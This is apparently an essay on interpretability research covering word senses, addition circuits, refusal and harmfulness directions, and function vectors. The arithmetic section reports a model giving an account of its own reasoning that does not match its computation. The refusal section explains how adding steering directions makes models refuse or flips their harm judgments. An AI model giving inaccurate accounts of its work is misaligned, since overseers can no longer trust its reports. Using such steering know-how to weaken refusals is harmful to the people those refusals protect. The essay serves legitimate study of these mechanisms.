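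Once the model has written "bank", the word becomes its next input, and the input vector is also the same for both senses. Later positions can't use the final hidden state at "the", because attention uses only the inputs to each layer. The model therefore has to recover the sense from earlier positions. It could use "rowed" and "boat" again, or the middle-layer states at "the", if those already contained the sense when the model chose the word. To find out which, researchers need evidence about words a model is about to write, but nearly all the evidence so far is about words it has already read.

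### Words the model has read

Tuomi compared "The steep bank was" with "The closed bank was" in Phi-2, reading the difference at "bank". At layer 24, the difference gave "slopes" and "erosion" at one end and "doors" and "closed" at the other. At layer 28, that other end gave "branch". "Slopes" and "doors" could come from the adjectives alone, since a steep roof slopes and a closed shop has doors. "Erosion" and "branch" are better signs that the model has distinguished the two kinds of bank. Tuomi didn't follow up with an intervention.

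The "hot dog" case has much better support. The difference between "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" reads as food at one end and pet care at the other, and Tuomi tested which parts of it affect the prediction. This took three directions, each a difference of averages over other nouns:

- Edibility is the average for foods such as steak and burgers, minus the average for objects such as rocks and chairs.
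- Petness is the average for pets such as puppies and kittens, minus the same objects.
- Temperature is the average for hot soup, coffee and water, minus the average for the same things cold.

Tuomi then moved the "cold dog" state toward the "hot dog" state along one or more of these directions and measured the food share, which is the probability of food words divided by the combined probability of food and animal words. The share is 0.00 for the unchanged "cold dog" prompt and 1.00 for "hot dog".

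| Change to the "cold dog" state | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hotter | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| more edible | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| less like a pet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| more edible and less like a pet | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Temperature made up a good part of the difference between the two states but had no effect on the prediction. Putting that difference into words could easily produce "steaming", which would describe the state correctly but be irrelevant to what the model does next.

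At layer 20, edibility and lack of petness do almost nothing separately and nearly everything together. Tuomi concludes that the model needs both at once to treat the dog as food. That may be right, but the numbers don't require any special interaction, because a share between 0 and 1 hides large changes near its ends. The log-odds, $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$, are a fairer scale. On it, 0.03 becomes −3.5, 0.01 becomes −4.6 and 0.98 becomes 3.9. If the two changes simply add, the starting value $x$ has to satisfy

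$$x + (-3.5 - x) + (-4.6 - x) = 3.9,$$

which gives $x = -12$. That is a food share of about six in a million, which would round to the reported 0.00. The results at the other three layers fit the same starting value. So edibility and lack of petness could each push the model toward food independently, by 8.5 and 7.4 units, with neither push large enough to get there alone. An unrounded figure for the starting share would show whether this simpler explanation works.

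These results come from one pair of prompts in one model. The directions also overlap somewhat (cosine 0.37), so they aren't completely separate.

Tuomi used activation patching to find where the food meaning is at each stage. Tuomi ran the model on "The hot dog was" and replaced the state at one word and one layer with the corresponding state from "The cold dog was".

| Patched word | Layer | Probability of a food word next | What the continuation describes |
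|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.16 | food that is too spicy |
| dog | 2 | 0.00 | an animal panting |
| dog | 8 | 0.02 | something that appeals to children |
| dog | 20 | 0.13 | food that is too spicy |
| was | 2 | 0.16 | food that costs more than a hamburger |
| was | 12 | 0.06 | food going into an oven |
| was | 20 | 0.00 | an animal shivering |

The meaning depends on the state at "dog" in the early layers and on the state at "was" by layer 20. Patching the state at "hot" has little effect even at layer 2, apparently because attention has already copied the word to "dog". Tuomi proposes that the MLP in layer 4 detects the compound at "dog", and then an attention head in layer 5 writes food words such as "cooked" and "eaten" into the state at "was".

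In the table, a patch at "dog" in layer 8 cuts the probability of a food word from 0.16 to 0.02, even though this head has already acted by then. The head therefore seems to carry only part of the meaning across, and later layers must carry much of it. Tuomi treats the patching as a qualitative trace, partly because other components can compensate for a patched one and hide its effect.

The food meaning can be present even when no food word is readable. Tuomi's probe for food and animal nouns, described earlier, detected the food meaning at "dog" in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also detected that meaning in Pythia-1.4B, where a single pair of prompts gave no food word in the top ten either.

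*Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives a general reason for such gaps. A probe learns whichever direction best separates the labels. The model chooses between two words using only the difference between their rows in the unembedding, and the information may lie along another direction. Early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell singular subjects from plural ones before the model's scores favored the right verb. For "hot dog", Tuomi's patching evidence that a model uses the distinction covers only Phi-2, although Qwen's continuation, "a popular food item", suggests that Qwen uses it too.

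A much larger study is less informative about senses than it seems. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tested roughly 250 ambiguous words in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. Some had unrelated meanings, like "bank", and others had meanings that drifted apart, like "mouse". They placed each word in two sentences and compared the hidden states at the word. In Qwen, the median cosine distance between the two states was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones, but the logit lens predictions for the two states differed most at the end. Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers keep the two senses apart in a way that cosine distance does not capture.

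But these models read from left to right, and some of the sentences put the clue after the ambiguous word. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the model has read only "The bank" when it reaches "bank", so the state there can't reflect the river. The example pair for the patching experiment is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The two sentences are identical through "bank", so their states at that word are identical too, and swapping them can't change anything. Other examples, such as "The grizzly bear" and "She couldn't bear", put the clue first, but it isn't clear how many of the pairs do.

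As a control, Scott and colleagues compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The two states of "cat" were much closer together than the states of the ambiguous words. But the control sentences contain the same words in a different order, while the test sentences contain mostly different words, so differences in topic and grammar could produce the larger distances without any difference in sense.

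In the patching experiment, swapping late states carries over about 95% of the top predictions. This result is also close to guaranteed, because the last hidden state at a position determines the prediction there. Swapping states in the middle layers carries over 66 to 79% of the top predictions for words with unrelated meanings. That result is more informative, but it too could reflect other differences between the sentences.

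A fairer comparison would include the same word with the same meaning in two different sentences. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses this design to test sparse autoencoders. Each sentence pair is labeled for whether a word such as "space" keeps its meaning, so a researcher can check whether the autoencoder's features change with the meaning or only with the surrounding words.

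### Words the model is about to write

The most direct evidence about a word that hasn't appeared yet comes from an older kind of network, the LSTM, which carries a running memory from one word to the next. Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019), in *Putting words in context*, studied an LSTM that read text in both directions and predicted each word from the words before and after it. They compared the network's states after reading a word with the predictive states it used to predict a word it hadn't seen.

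They trained probes to recover two vectors from each state. The first was the word's own input vector, which combines all its senses. The second was the average vector of the substitutes that people had proposed for the word in that sentence. For "show", the substitutes included "demonstrate" and "indicate" in one sentence, and "program" and "series" in another. The scores are cosines between the recovered vector and the true one.

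| State | Word itself | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| after reading the word, layer 1 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| after reading the word, layer 3 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| predictive, layer 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| predictive, layer 3 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

After the network read a word, its state revealed more about the word itself than about the word's meaning in the sentence, while the reverse was true before it read the word. Aina and colleagues suggest that context alone indicates the relevant part of a word's meaning, whereas the word's own vector includes senses that the sentence rules out.

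The best predictive state has a cosine of only 0.41 with the substitutes, lower than the 0.45 for the word's ordinary vector, which uses no context. Some of that 0.41 may also reflect grammar, because a state that predicts a verb will be closer to "demonstrate" than to "series" even if it represents little else about the meaning. An LSTM that has seen the rest of the sentence also has information that a modern language model lacks.

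No transformer study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the state just before "bank" represents the coming sense. The closest recent work concerns the choice between "a" and "an", which requires some information about the word after the article. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) fitted a map from the hidden state where the model chooses the article to the final state one position later, which determines the word after the article. In late layers the mapped state predicted that word, so when the model chooses "an", its state already contains a prediction of the following word, such as "apple".

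A map can predict a token without identifying its meaning, though. "Bank" takes "a" in either meaning, so the article doesn't distinguish them, and even a perfect prediction of "bank" would not show which meaning the model represented, if any.

A probe could look for the sense of "bank" at "the" in the two sentences about rowing and depositing, but it would probably succeed just by detecting that "boat" or "check" appeared earlier. Patching would be more informative. A researcher could swap the middle-layer states at "the" between the two prompts, insert "bank" as the next word in both, and see how the model continues. If the model then wrote about deposits after the rowing prompt, it would be reusing the sense it had when it chose the word. If nothing changed, it would more likely be computing the sense again from "rowed" and "boat".

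### Several routes to a number

In arithmetic, researchers have traced much more of what happens before the model produces the word. The best example is still "36 + 59" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path estimates the sum and another looks up its last digit. The two paths run in parallel, each in several steps.

| Path | First features | Middle features | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
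| rough | add something near 57 | something near 36 plus something near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
| exact | add a number ending in 9 | a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

Neither path does the whole addition. The rough path gives 92, which is off by three, and the exact path gives only the last digit, 5. Together they determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This works as long as the rough estimate is within five of the true sum.

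When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced the "95" in that conversation and found the same features as before. The model's account is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but none of the traced features carries a 1. According to the researchers, a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic separately. The two need not match, so asking a model which operation it used is not a reliable way to find out.

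The exact path depends on a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which is also active well outside arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation starts at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature is active where the model predicts that the observation will end at minute 45. It is also active in a table of costs that rise by a steady amount, and in the journal citation discussed earlier. For the citation, the model uses five of the features from the simple sums, along with others for journals founded around 1960 and for founding years that end in 0.

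These cases are a natural version of the fixed-operation test, because the step from 6 and 9 to a final 5 stays the same while the full number and its subject change. The feature accounts for only that step. The model must first determine that addition is needed and select the two numbers to add, and the researchers haven't worked out how it does that across such different texts.

The same calculation can also have different uses within one problem. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push directly toward the answer "9", as they would if the problem ended there. The multiplication sign and the brackets activate other features, which represent the type of expression, and when these are active, the features for 4 + 5 also feed a later step that leads to 27. The push toward "9" remains, but other effects outweigh it.

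A feature's direct effect on a word therefore changes less from problem to problem than its role does. The features for 4 + 5 favor "9" both when nine is the answer and when it is an intermediate step in a longer problem. A researcher who measured only this direct effect would probably label them "say 9", and would miss how the model uses them in the longer problem.

### Refusals that open with the same word

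Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize", so the first token is usually "I". The model starts this way both when someone asks for an advertisement for cleaning with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which produces a toxic gas, and when someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name it doesn't recognize. In the first case, features for the danger activate features for harmful requests, which lead to the refusal. In the second, the "I" comes from features for unfamiliar names and features for being unable to answer. The features for being unable to answer are active by default and become inactive when the model recognizes a name. We can't tell from the "I" alone which of these computations produced it.

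Even when a model refuses a harmful request, its judgment that the request is harmful is difficult to separate from the refusal. Models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a probe trained on such examples could be detecting either the harm or the coming refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also included harmless requests that the model refused and harmful ones that it accepted. This gives the four combinations of harm and response that the method of subtraction requires.

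They looked at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At each position, they checked which group of ordinary examples the mistakes resembled more.

| Position | Harmless requests that the model refused resemble | Harmful requests that the model accepted resemble |
|---|---|---|
| end of the instruction | other harmless requests | other harmful requests |
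| end of the prompt | other refused requests | other accepted requests |

The states therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and by the response the model is about to give at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these groupings, and in Llama 2 the cosine between them was only about 0.1. They also report that the harmfulness direction can vary between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent, as we'd expect if many judgments lead to one type of response.

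Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the models refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, it answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

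The first half of this result is convincing, because a direction that only made the model decline shouldn't produce "Certainly". The second half is weaker, since "No" is both the correct answer about a cake and a typical word of refusal. The model would answer "No" if the refusal direction had no effect on its judgment, but also if the direction simply favored words like "No". A dangerous request helps to distinguish these explanations. When asked about one, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". Taken literally, "No" means that the request is harmless. That would be odd if the direction represented a cautious judgment, but natural if it favored refusal words.

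A reader commented on the researchers' post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that someone who declines to answer a question hasn't answered "No" to it. The researchers replied that they use "refusal" mainly as a functional label, and that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by producing refusal tokens. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining at all. So the judgment of harm, the decision to decline, and the words that usually express that decision may be three separate things. The researchers' evidence separates the judgment of harm from the other two, but doesn't separate the decision from the words.

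Later work supports the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. *HARC* (2026) also describes them as separable directions, and proposes a training method that ties them together so that refusal follows the model's judgment of harm more reliably. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extends the comparison to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The cosine between the harm direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction at a later position was 0.16.

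The cosine of 0.16 compares directions from two different positions, so some of the difference between them could come from the change of position. When Reblitz-Richardson took both directions at the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.977, but those directions came from overlapping sets of requests and would have been similar however the model represents harm and refusal. The 0.16 is also well above the 0.02 or so that we'd expect from two unrelated directions in a state with a few thousand numbers. A low cosine is weaker evidence that harm and refusal are represented separately than an intervention that changes one and leaves the other alone.

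Attempts to repeat the intervention have had mixed results. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the model's answers about harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test where the added vector was the same size as a random control vector. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim only on the Qwen result.

Refusal may be separate from moral judgment, but it must still depend on some information in the model's state. Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of the model's moral knowledge this includes, using 42 pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgments. The test swapped parts of the state between the two members of each pair, but only along the directions most related to morality, starting with one direction and increasing to 16. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, going from three directions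 to 16 raised the share of the full effect on moral judgment from 46% to 66%. The share for refusal barely changed, from 27% to 24%, and was close to what a single harm direction achieved. Refusal in OLMo thus seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm, although with so few pairs, the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap includes zero.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the swaps carried over 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgment, so its refusals seem to draw on much the same moral information as its judgments. Two models can thus open a refusal with the same word while drawing on quite different amounts of moral information.

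## Does an operation have a representation of its own?

Most of the experiments so far isolated the operation by cancelling or varying everything else. A more direct approach is to extract the operation as a vector, add that vector to a new prompt, and see whether the model applies the operation to a new operand. If the same vector leads to "big" after "small" and to "cold" after "hot", it can't just represent one answer. It could still represent a set of likely answers, or the operation in only one format.

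### Two ways to make a function vector

A model can infer a task from examples. After "hot: cold, tall: short, small:", it will probably write "big", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023) looked for the part of the model that holds the inferred task. They averaged the hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts like this one. Then they gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a single new word and added the average to layer 12 as the model read it. GPT-J gave the antonym 24.3% of the time.

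That average contains much besides the task, so they looked for the attention heads that carry it. A head is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention step, each moving its own information between positions. To score a head, they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot: short, tall: cold, small:", and replaced the head's output with its average over prompts with correct examples. The score is the gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

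$$\text{score} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head replaced}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

They averaged each head's score over many tasks and kept the ten best of GPT-J's 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{\text{selected heads}} \bar{a}_{\text{head, task}}$$

The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and plurals. It covers only questions the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

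| Added to the hidden state | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| average hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

The antonym vector also worked inside ordinary sentences. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave the antonym of x 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it. This is good evidence that the vector carries an operation, because it overrode the one named in the prompt.

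The vector doesn't perform the operation by itself. Suppose that adding $v$ to the representation of a word gave its antonym directly. Then

$$\text{small} + v = \text{big}, \qquad \text{big} + v = \text{small},$$

and adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$. No fixed shift can work in both directions, so the rest of the model has to compute the answer from the vector and the operand together. In line with this, Todd and colleagues found that the vector lost most of its effect in late layers, where little computation remains.

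A second method doesn't require a search for heads. The researcher averages the hidden state over prompts with examples and subtracts the average over the same questions without them:

$$v = \text{average}(h \mid \text{examples}) - \text{average}(h \mid \text{no examples})$$

This cancels what the two kinds of prompt share, whereas Todd and colleagues add up the heads' raw averages. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) combines the two ideas. It keeps selected heads but uses only the part of their output that differs from a predicted average.

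### Is the vector a list of likely answers?

A function vector for capitals might just raise the scores of city names and leave the model to select the one that fits the country. In that case, the vector would represent a set of possible answers rather than an operation.

To test this, Todd and colleagues read their vectors through the unembedding. The vectors often did favor words from the task's range of answers, so the objection has some force. But new vectors built to match those words didn't work as well as the originals, so the originals must contain more than a preference for those words.

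This result applies only to the leading words. The section on subtraction showed that when the unembedding has full rank, the scores of all the tokens determine a vector almost completely. Reconstructing the vector from all the scores would therefore recover the operation too.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, repeated the reading with difference-of-means vectors for 12 tasks. Depending on the model, an average of only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens matched any correct answer to the task. Even vectors that steered the model with over 90% accuracy gave fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". The vector for naming a word's first letter was a partial exception. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 82% of its top tokens were single letters, though not the right ones for any particular word.

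These readings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the vectors worked best in fairly early layers, where the logit lens gives mostly noise for ordinary hidden states too. An unreadable vector from such a layer could still contain a list of answers in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode.

### Steering where the lens finds no answer

Nadaf's main experiment compared the vectors' effects with what could be read with the logit lens, and Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the lens showed no answer. The study used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, with eight templates for each task, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". To make each vector, Nadaf took the model's activations on 15 prompts with five examples and subtracted its activations on the same 15 questions without examples. Nadaf then added the vector to the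 activations on new questions, in the same template or one of the seven others.

This made $8 \times 7 \times 12 \times 6 = 4{,}032$ combinations of two templates, a task and a model. Changing the template usually reduced accuracy little, if at all. In the base version of Llama, the antonym vectors reached 74% accuracy both in their own templates and in others, but accuracy on translation into Spanish fell from 83% to 66%.

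For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf checked whether steering gave the right answer more than 10% of the time, and whether the lens, at any layer, ranked the answer's first token in its top ten for more than 10% of the questions.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens finds no answer | 10 | 1 |

The most striking case is the capitals task in the base version of Llama, where steering reached 88% and the lens never passed 5.6%. Nadaf concludes that function vectors hold instructions for a computation rather than answers, and that they work through pathways the lens can't detect.

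The conclusion about instructions may well be right, but this comparison is poor evidence for it. The two methods agreed in 59 of the 72 cases, and the imbalance of 10 to 3 among the rest depends on the counting rule. Nadaf's stated rule uses steering accuracy averaged over the eight templates, but the published counts match the accuracy of the best template. Applying the stated rule to the reported averages gives 9 cases of steering without a readable answer and 8 of the reverse, which is nearly even. The counts also depend on the 10% threshold. One of the ten cases, synonyms in the tuned Mistral, fell just below it with a lens score of 9.1%.

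A more serious problem is that Nadaf applied the lens to runs without steering. In seven of the ten cases, the unsteered model answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. The base version of Llama, for example, got 8% of the capitals right. The lens didn't show the correct answer in those runs, but the model rarely gave it either, so the result isn't evidence of a hidden answer.

The other three cases all involve naming a word's first letter. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, up to three for this task. That test is very easy to pass when the answer is a single letter, since a model that just repeated "apple" would produce an "a" and seem to get credit for it.

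Nadaf also ran the lens on steered states, which is the fairer comparison. In the tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens's score for the colors of objects from about 1% to 92%, so the answer became readable once the model was giving it. But for capitals in the base version of Llama, the lens reached only 7.8% even with steering.

That figure is hard to reconcile with 88% accuracy. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction. The unsteered readings included that layer, and if the steered ones did too, the right capital was missing from the ten most likely next tokens over 90% of the time. The model could still have named it a few tokens later, as in "the city of Paris", because the steering score allowed up to five tokens, while the lens covered only the next one. Or the lens test may have checked for the wrong version of the token, such as "Paris" without the space before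 it. Either explanation seems more likely than a pathway that the lens can't detect even at the last layer.

### Stronger decoders

Nadaf tried a tuned lens to see whether a better decoder could find the missing answers. It made the answer readable in only 1 of 14 cases, the first-letter task in the tuned Llama, where the score rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. But this tuned lens could only scale and shift each coordinate of the state separately, whereas the usual version can also mix coordinates.

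The 14 cases include the ten in the table above. The other four appear to come from a task that reverses the sentiment of a sentence. For the table, Nadaf counted that task as readable if the state pointed toward words of the right sentiment. The second count seems to be based on the answer's first token instead, which would add one case in each of four models.

Nadaf also trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the unsteered state, and tested it on words it hadn't trained on. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical network on randomly reassigned answers. The first network beat the control by the required margin of at least five percentage points in 5 of the 10 cases.

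Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder. Three of them are about the colors of objects. The right color was among the network's top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time, but the control scored 88 to 99%. The task has only about eight colors, so ten guesses can cover all of them, and even a network that got every color right could hardly have beaten the control.

For past tenses in the base version of Mistral, the network never had the right word in its top ten, although the lens always did. The network probably failed because most of the test words weren't among the answers it trained on. Since it can fail even when the information is present, its failure on the remaining cases is weak evidence that the information was missing.

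Another reason for caution about what these vectors represent is that every template already names the operation, and all 4,032 combinations keep the task the same. The difference between prompts with and without examples also includes a signal to answer at once, in a word or two. A vector with only that signal might help a model complete "The capital of France is" without containing anything about capitals. Adding the vector for plurals to the prompts about capitals would test this. Todd and colleagues' results are better evidence that a vector can carry an operation, because their vectors had to supply it when the prompt was a bare word or asked for a synonym instead.

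### The operation or the format?

Todd and colleagues took their vectors from lists of examples, but a prompt can also state the task in an instruction. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, made function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on prompts with no examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

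The two kinds of vector came mostly from different heads. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would usually share none, so the overlap is real, though small. Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either alone, but in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector.

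The form of the question matters even more. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven operations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, in three formats. One was a list of English examples, another used French or Spanish, and the third was multiple choice, where the model answers with the letter of one of four options, such as the letter for "flat" when asked for the opposite of "spherical".

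In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same operation had a cosine close to zero between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same type of format clustered tightly, with an average cosine of 0.90. The letters in the answers don't explain this separation, because the multiple-choice prompts still formed their own cluster when the model had to answer with the word instead of its letter.

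Opiełka and colleagues argue that if both formats shared a representation of the operation, the cosine would detect it. But a large format component can hide a shared operation. Suppose that the first coordinate is the operation (1 for antonyms, −1 for synonyms) and the other two are the formats:

| | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | (1, 10, 0) | (1, 0, 10) |
| Synonym | (−1, 10, 0) | (−1, 0, 10) |

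The cosine between the antonym vectors in the two formats is $1/101 \approx 0.01$, while the cosine between antonyms and synonyms in the same format is $99/101 \approx 0.98$. This resembles the pattern in Llama, yet subtracting each format's average leaves the same vector, (1, 0, 0), for antonyms in both formats. In Nadaf's experiment, too, cosine similarity was a poor guide to how well one template's vector worked in place of another's. Once the task was known, it explained at most another 1.1% of the variation.

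One of Opiełka and colleagues' own results suggests that the formats do share something. When they put attention heads' average outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts with scrambled examples, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. The gain from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts was only 0.02, perhaps because a multiple-choice question also requires the model to compare the options and find the matching letter.

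### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent an operation in the same way in every format. For each head, they collected its outputs on 1,050 prompts and made a table of the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs. They made a second table with a 1 for each pair of prompts that call for the same operation and a 0 for every other pair. They then ranked the heads by how well the two tables correlated. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector.

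These heads were almost entirely different from those in the function vectors. The two sets of top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models, and the two sets of top 20 shared at most four. The method selects heads for stability across formats, so the greater stability of concept vectors is unsurprising. It is more interesting to ask whether they affect the output.

Opiełka and colleagues tested this with prompts that mix two tasks. The model saw examples of antonyms and of translation into French, followed by "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave "sa", the start of the French "salé", a probability of 49%, and "sweet" 2%. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most with each antonym vector, in percentage points.

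| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The French function vector favored the beginnings of French antonyms such as "sucré" and "doux", and the multiple-choice vector favored the bracket that precedes an answer letter, while the concept vectors favored "sweet" each time. With Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English examples led to Spanish antonyms, so they don't encode the language of the answer. This agrees with the finding that antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku worked in three languages.

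But concept vectors do very little when the prompt has no examples. In the researchers' earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), function vectors reached 50% accuracy without examples in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in the 70B version, while concept vectors reached 14% and 2%. Concept vectors seem able to strengthen an operation that the prompt already suggests, but not to start one.

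The earlier paper also found that the model's concept vector could be correct when its answer was wrong. The concept-vector heads may therefore detect which operation the examples show, while other heads cause the model to carry it out. Opiełka and colleagues also consider that the concept-vector heads might be a backup the model seldom needs. In either case, the representation of the operation that depends least on format isn't the one that most influences the answer.

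The result for multiple choice may be less robust than the others. In the 2025 experiments, concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect on a similar mixed task, even though their cosine similarity to vectors from open-ended English prompts was about 0.7. Vectors from French prompts, with a similarity of about 0.8, worked as well as the English ones.

Some operations may have no common representation. The same paper tested "previous" and "next" on lists such as the days of the week and on rows of symbols in which the model had to find the item beside a marker. No head grouped the prompts by these operations across tasks. The best correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for verbal operations such as antonyms. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the symbol questions correctly. It might recall each list separately, without a general procedure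 for finding the next item.

### Moving an operation from numbers to letters

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested "previous" and "next" differently, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The domains were the integers from 0 to 15, the letters from a to p, and the sixteen four-digit binary strings. Each one wraps around, so 0 follows 15 and "a" follows "p". The three domains differ only in their symbols.

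Shan ran the model on the same integer $x$ with two prompts, one asking for the predecessor and the other for the successor, and subtracted the hidden states:

$$\Delta(x) = h(\text{predecessor}, x) - h(\text{successor}, x)$$

Shan then added this difference to the state for a prompt asking for the successor of the letter at position $x + 5$ in the alphabet, counting from 0. For $x = 3$, the letter was "i". If the operation transferred, the answer should change from "j" to "h". The offset distinguishes this from copying the answer to the integer prompt, which would give "c".

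The vector shifted the model's preference between "j" and "h" 55% as much as asking for the predecessor would, averaged over all inputs and both directions between the domains. Random vectors of the same length produced about 3% of that shift. But vectors for the wrong change of operation produced about 29%, so roughly half of the effect didn't depend on having the right operation. The right vectors outperformed the wrong ones by 37 percentage points in one direction between the domains and by 16 in the other.

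This was the only one of 36 combinations of wording, domains and operations that passed both rounds of the test. Shan measured a combination only if the model could do the tasks accurately, and only six qualified in the second round, so the result may be less rare than one in 36 suggests. The reverse change, from predecessor to successor, qualified with the same domains and wording, but it passed the first round and failed the second. A repeat with different software gave the same numbers, but it used the same model and inputs.

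The successful case also has a simpler explanation. The predecessor of any item is two places before its successor, so the vector might just move the answer back by two. That would work equally well for numbers and letters without any representation of "predecessor". The layers Shan used came before the layers where patching began to transfer answers, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

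One of Shan's other operations could separate the two. Reflection maps $x$ to $15 - x$, so the change from successor to reflection is

$$(15 - x) - (x + 1) = 14 - 2x,$$

which depends on $x$. A shift taken from 3 would be 8 places, but the item at 8 needs a shift of −2, which is 14 places with wrapping. A vector that stood only for a shift would therefore give the wrong answer. No change involving reflection passed both rounds.

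Shan's result is consistent with the absence of a shared "next" in Llama. Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs were similar across all prompts for an operation, while Shan calculated a separate difference for each input. Each difference could transfer individually even if no single vector works for every input.

### When the form of the answer changes the computation

The model may do different things in different formats, in which case the format is more than an obstacle to finding the operation. Picking an option from a list is a different task from producing a word without a list, so function vectors that differ between the two may accurately reflect what the model computes.

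The small addition models from the first section give a controlled example. A tokenizer normally affects both the numbers a model reads and the answer it writes, but Baeumel and colleagues varied the two separately when they trained these models. This gave four kinds of model with the same architecture and the same sums. The models wrote the last digit first. The table describes the five most accurate versions of each kind.

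| Numbers in the question | Answer | Correct sums | Answer digits that probes could read at "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| split into digits | digit by digit | 100% | only the one due next |
| whole | digit by digit | 98.6% | only the one due next |
| split into digits | one token | 98.9% | all three by the last layer |
| whole | one token | 85.3% | all three by the last layer |

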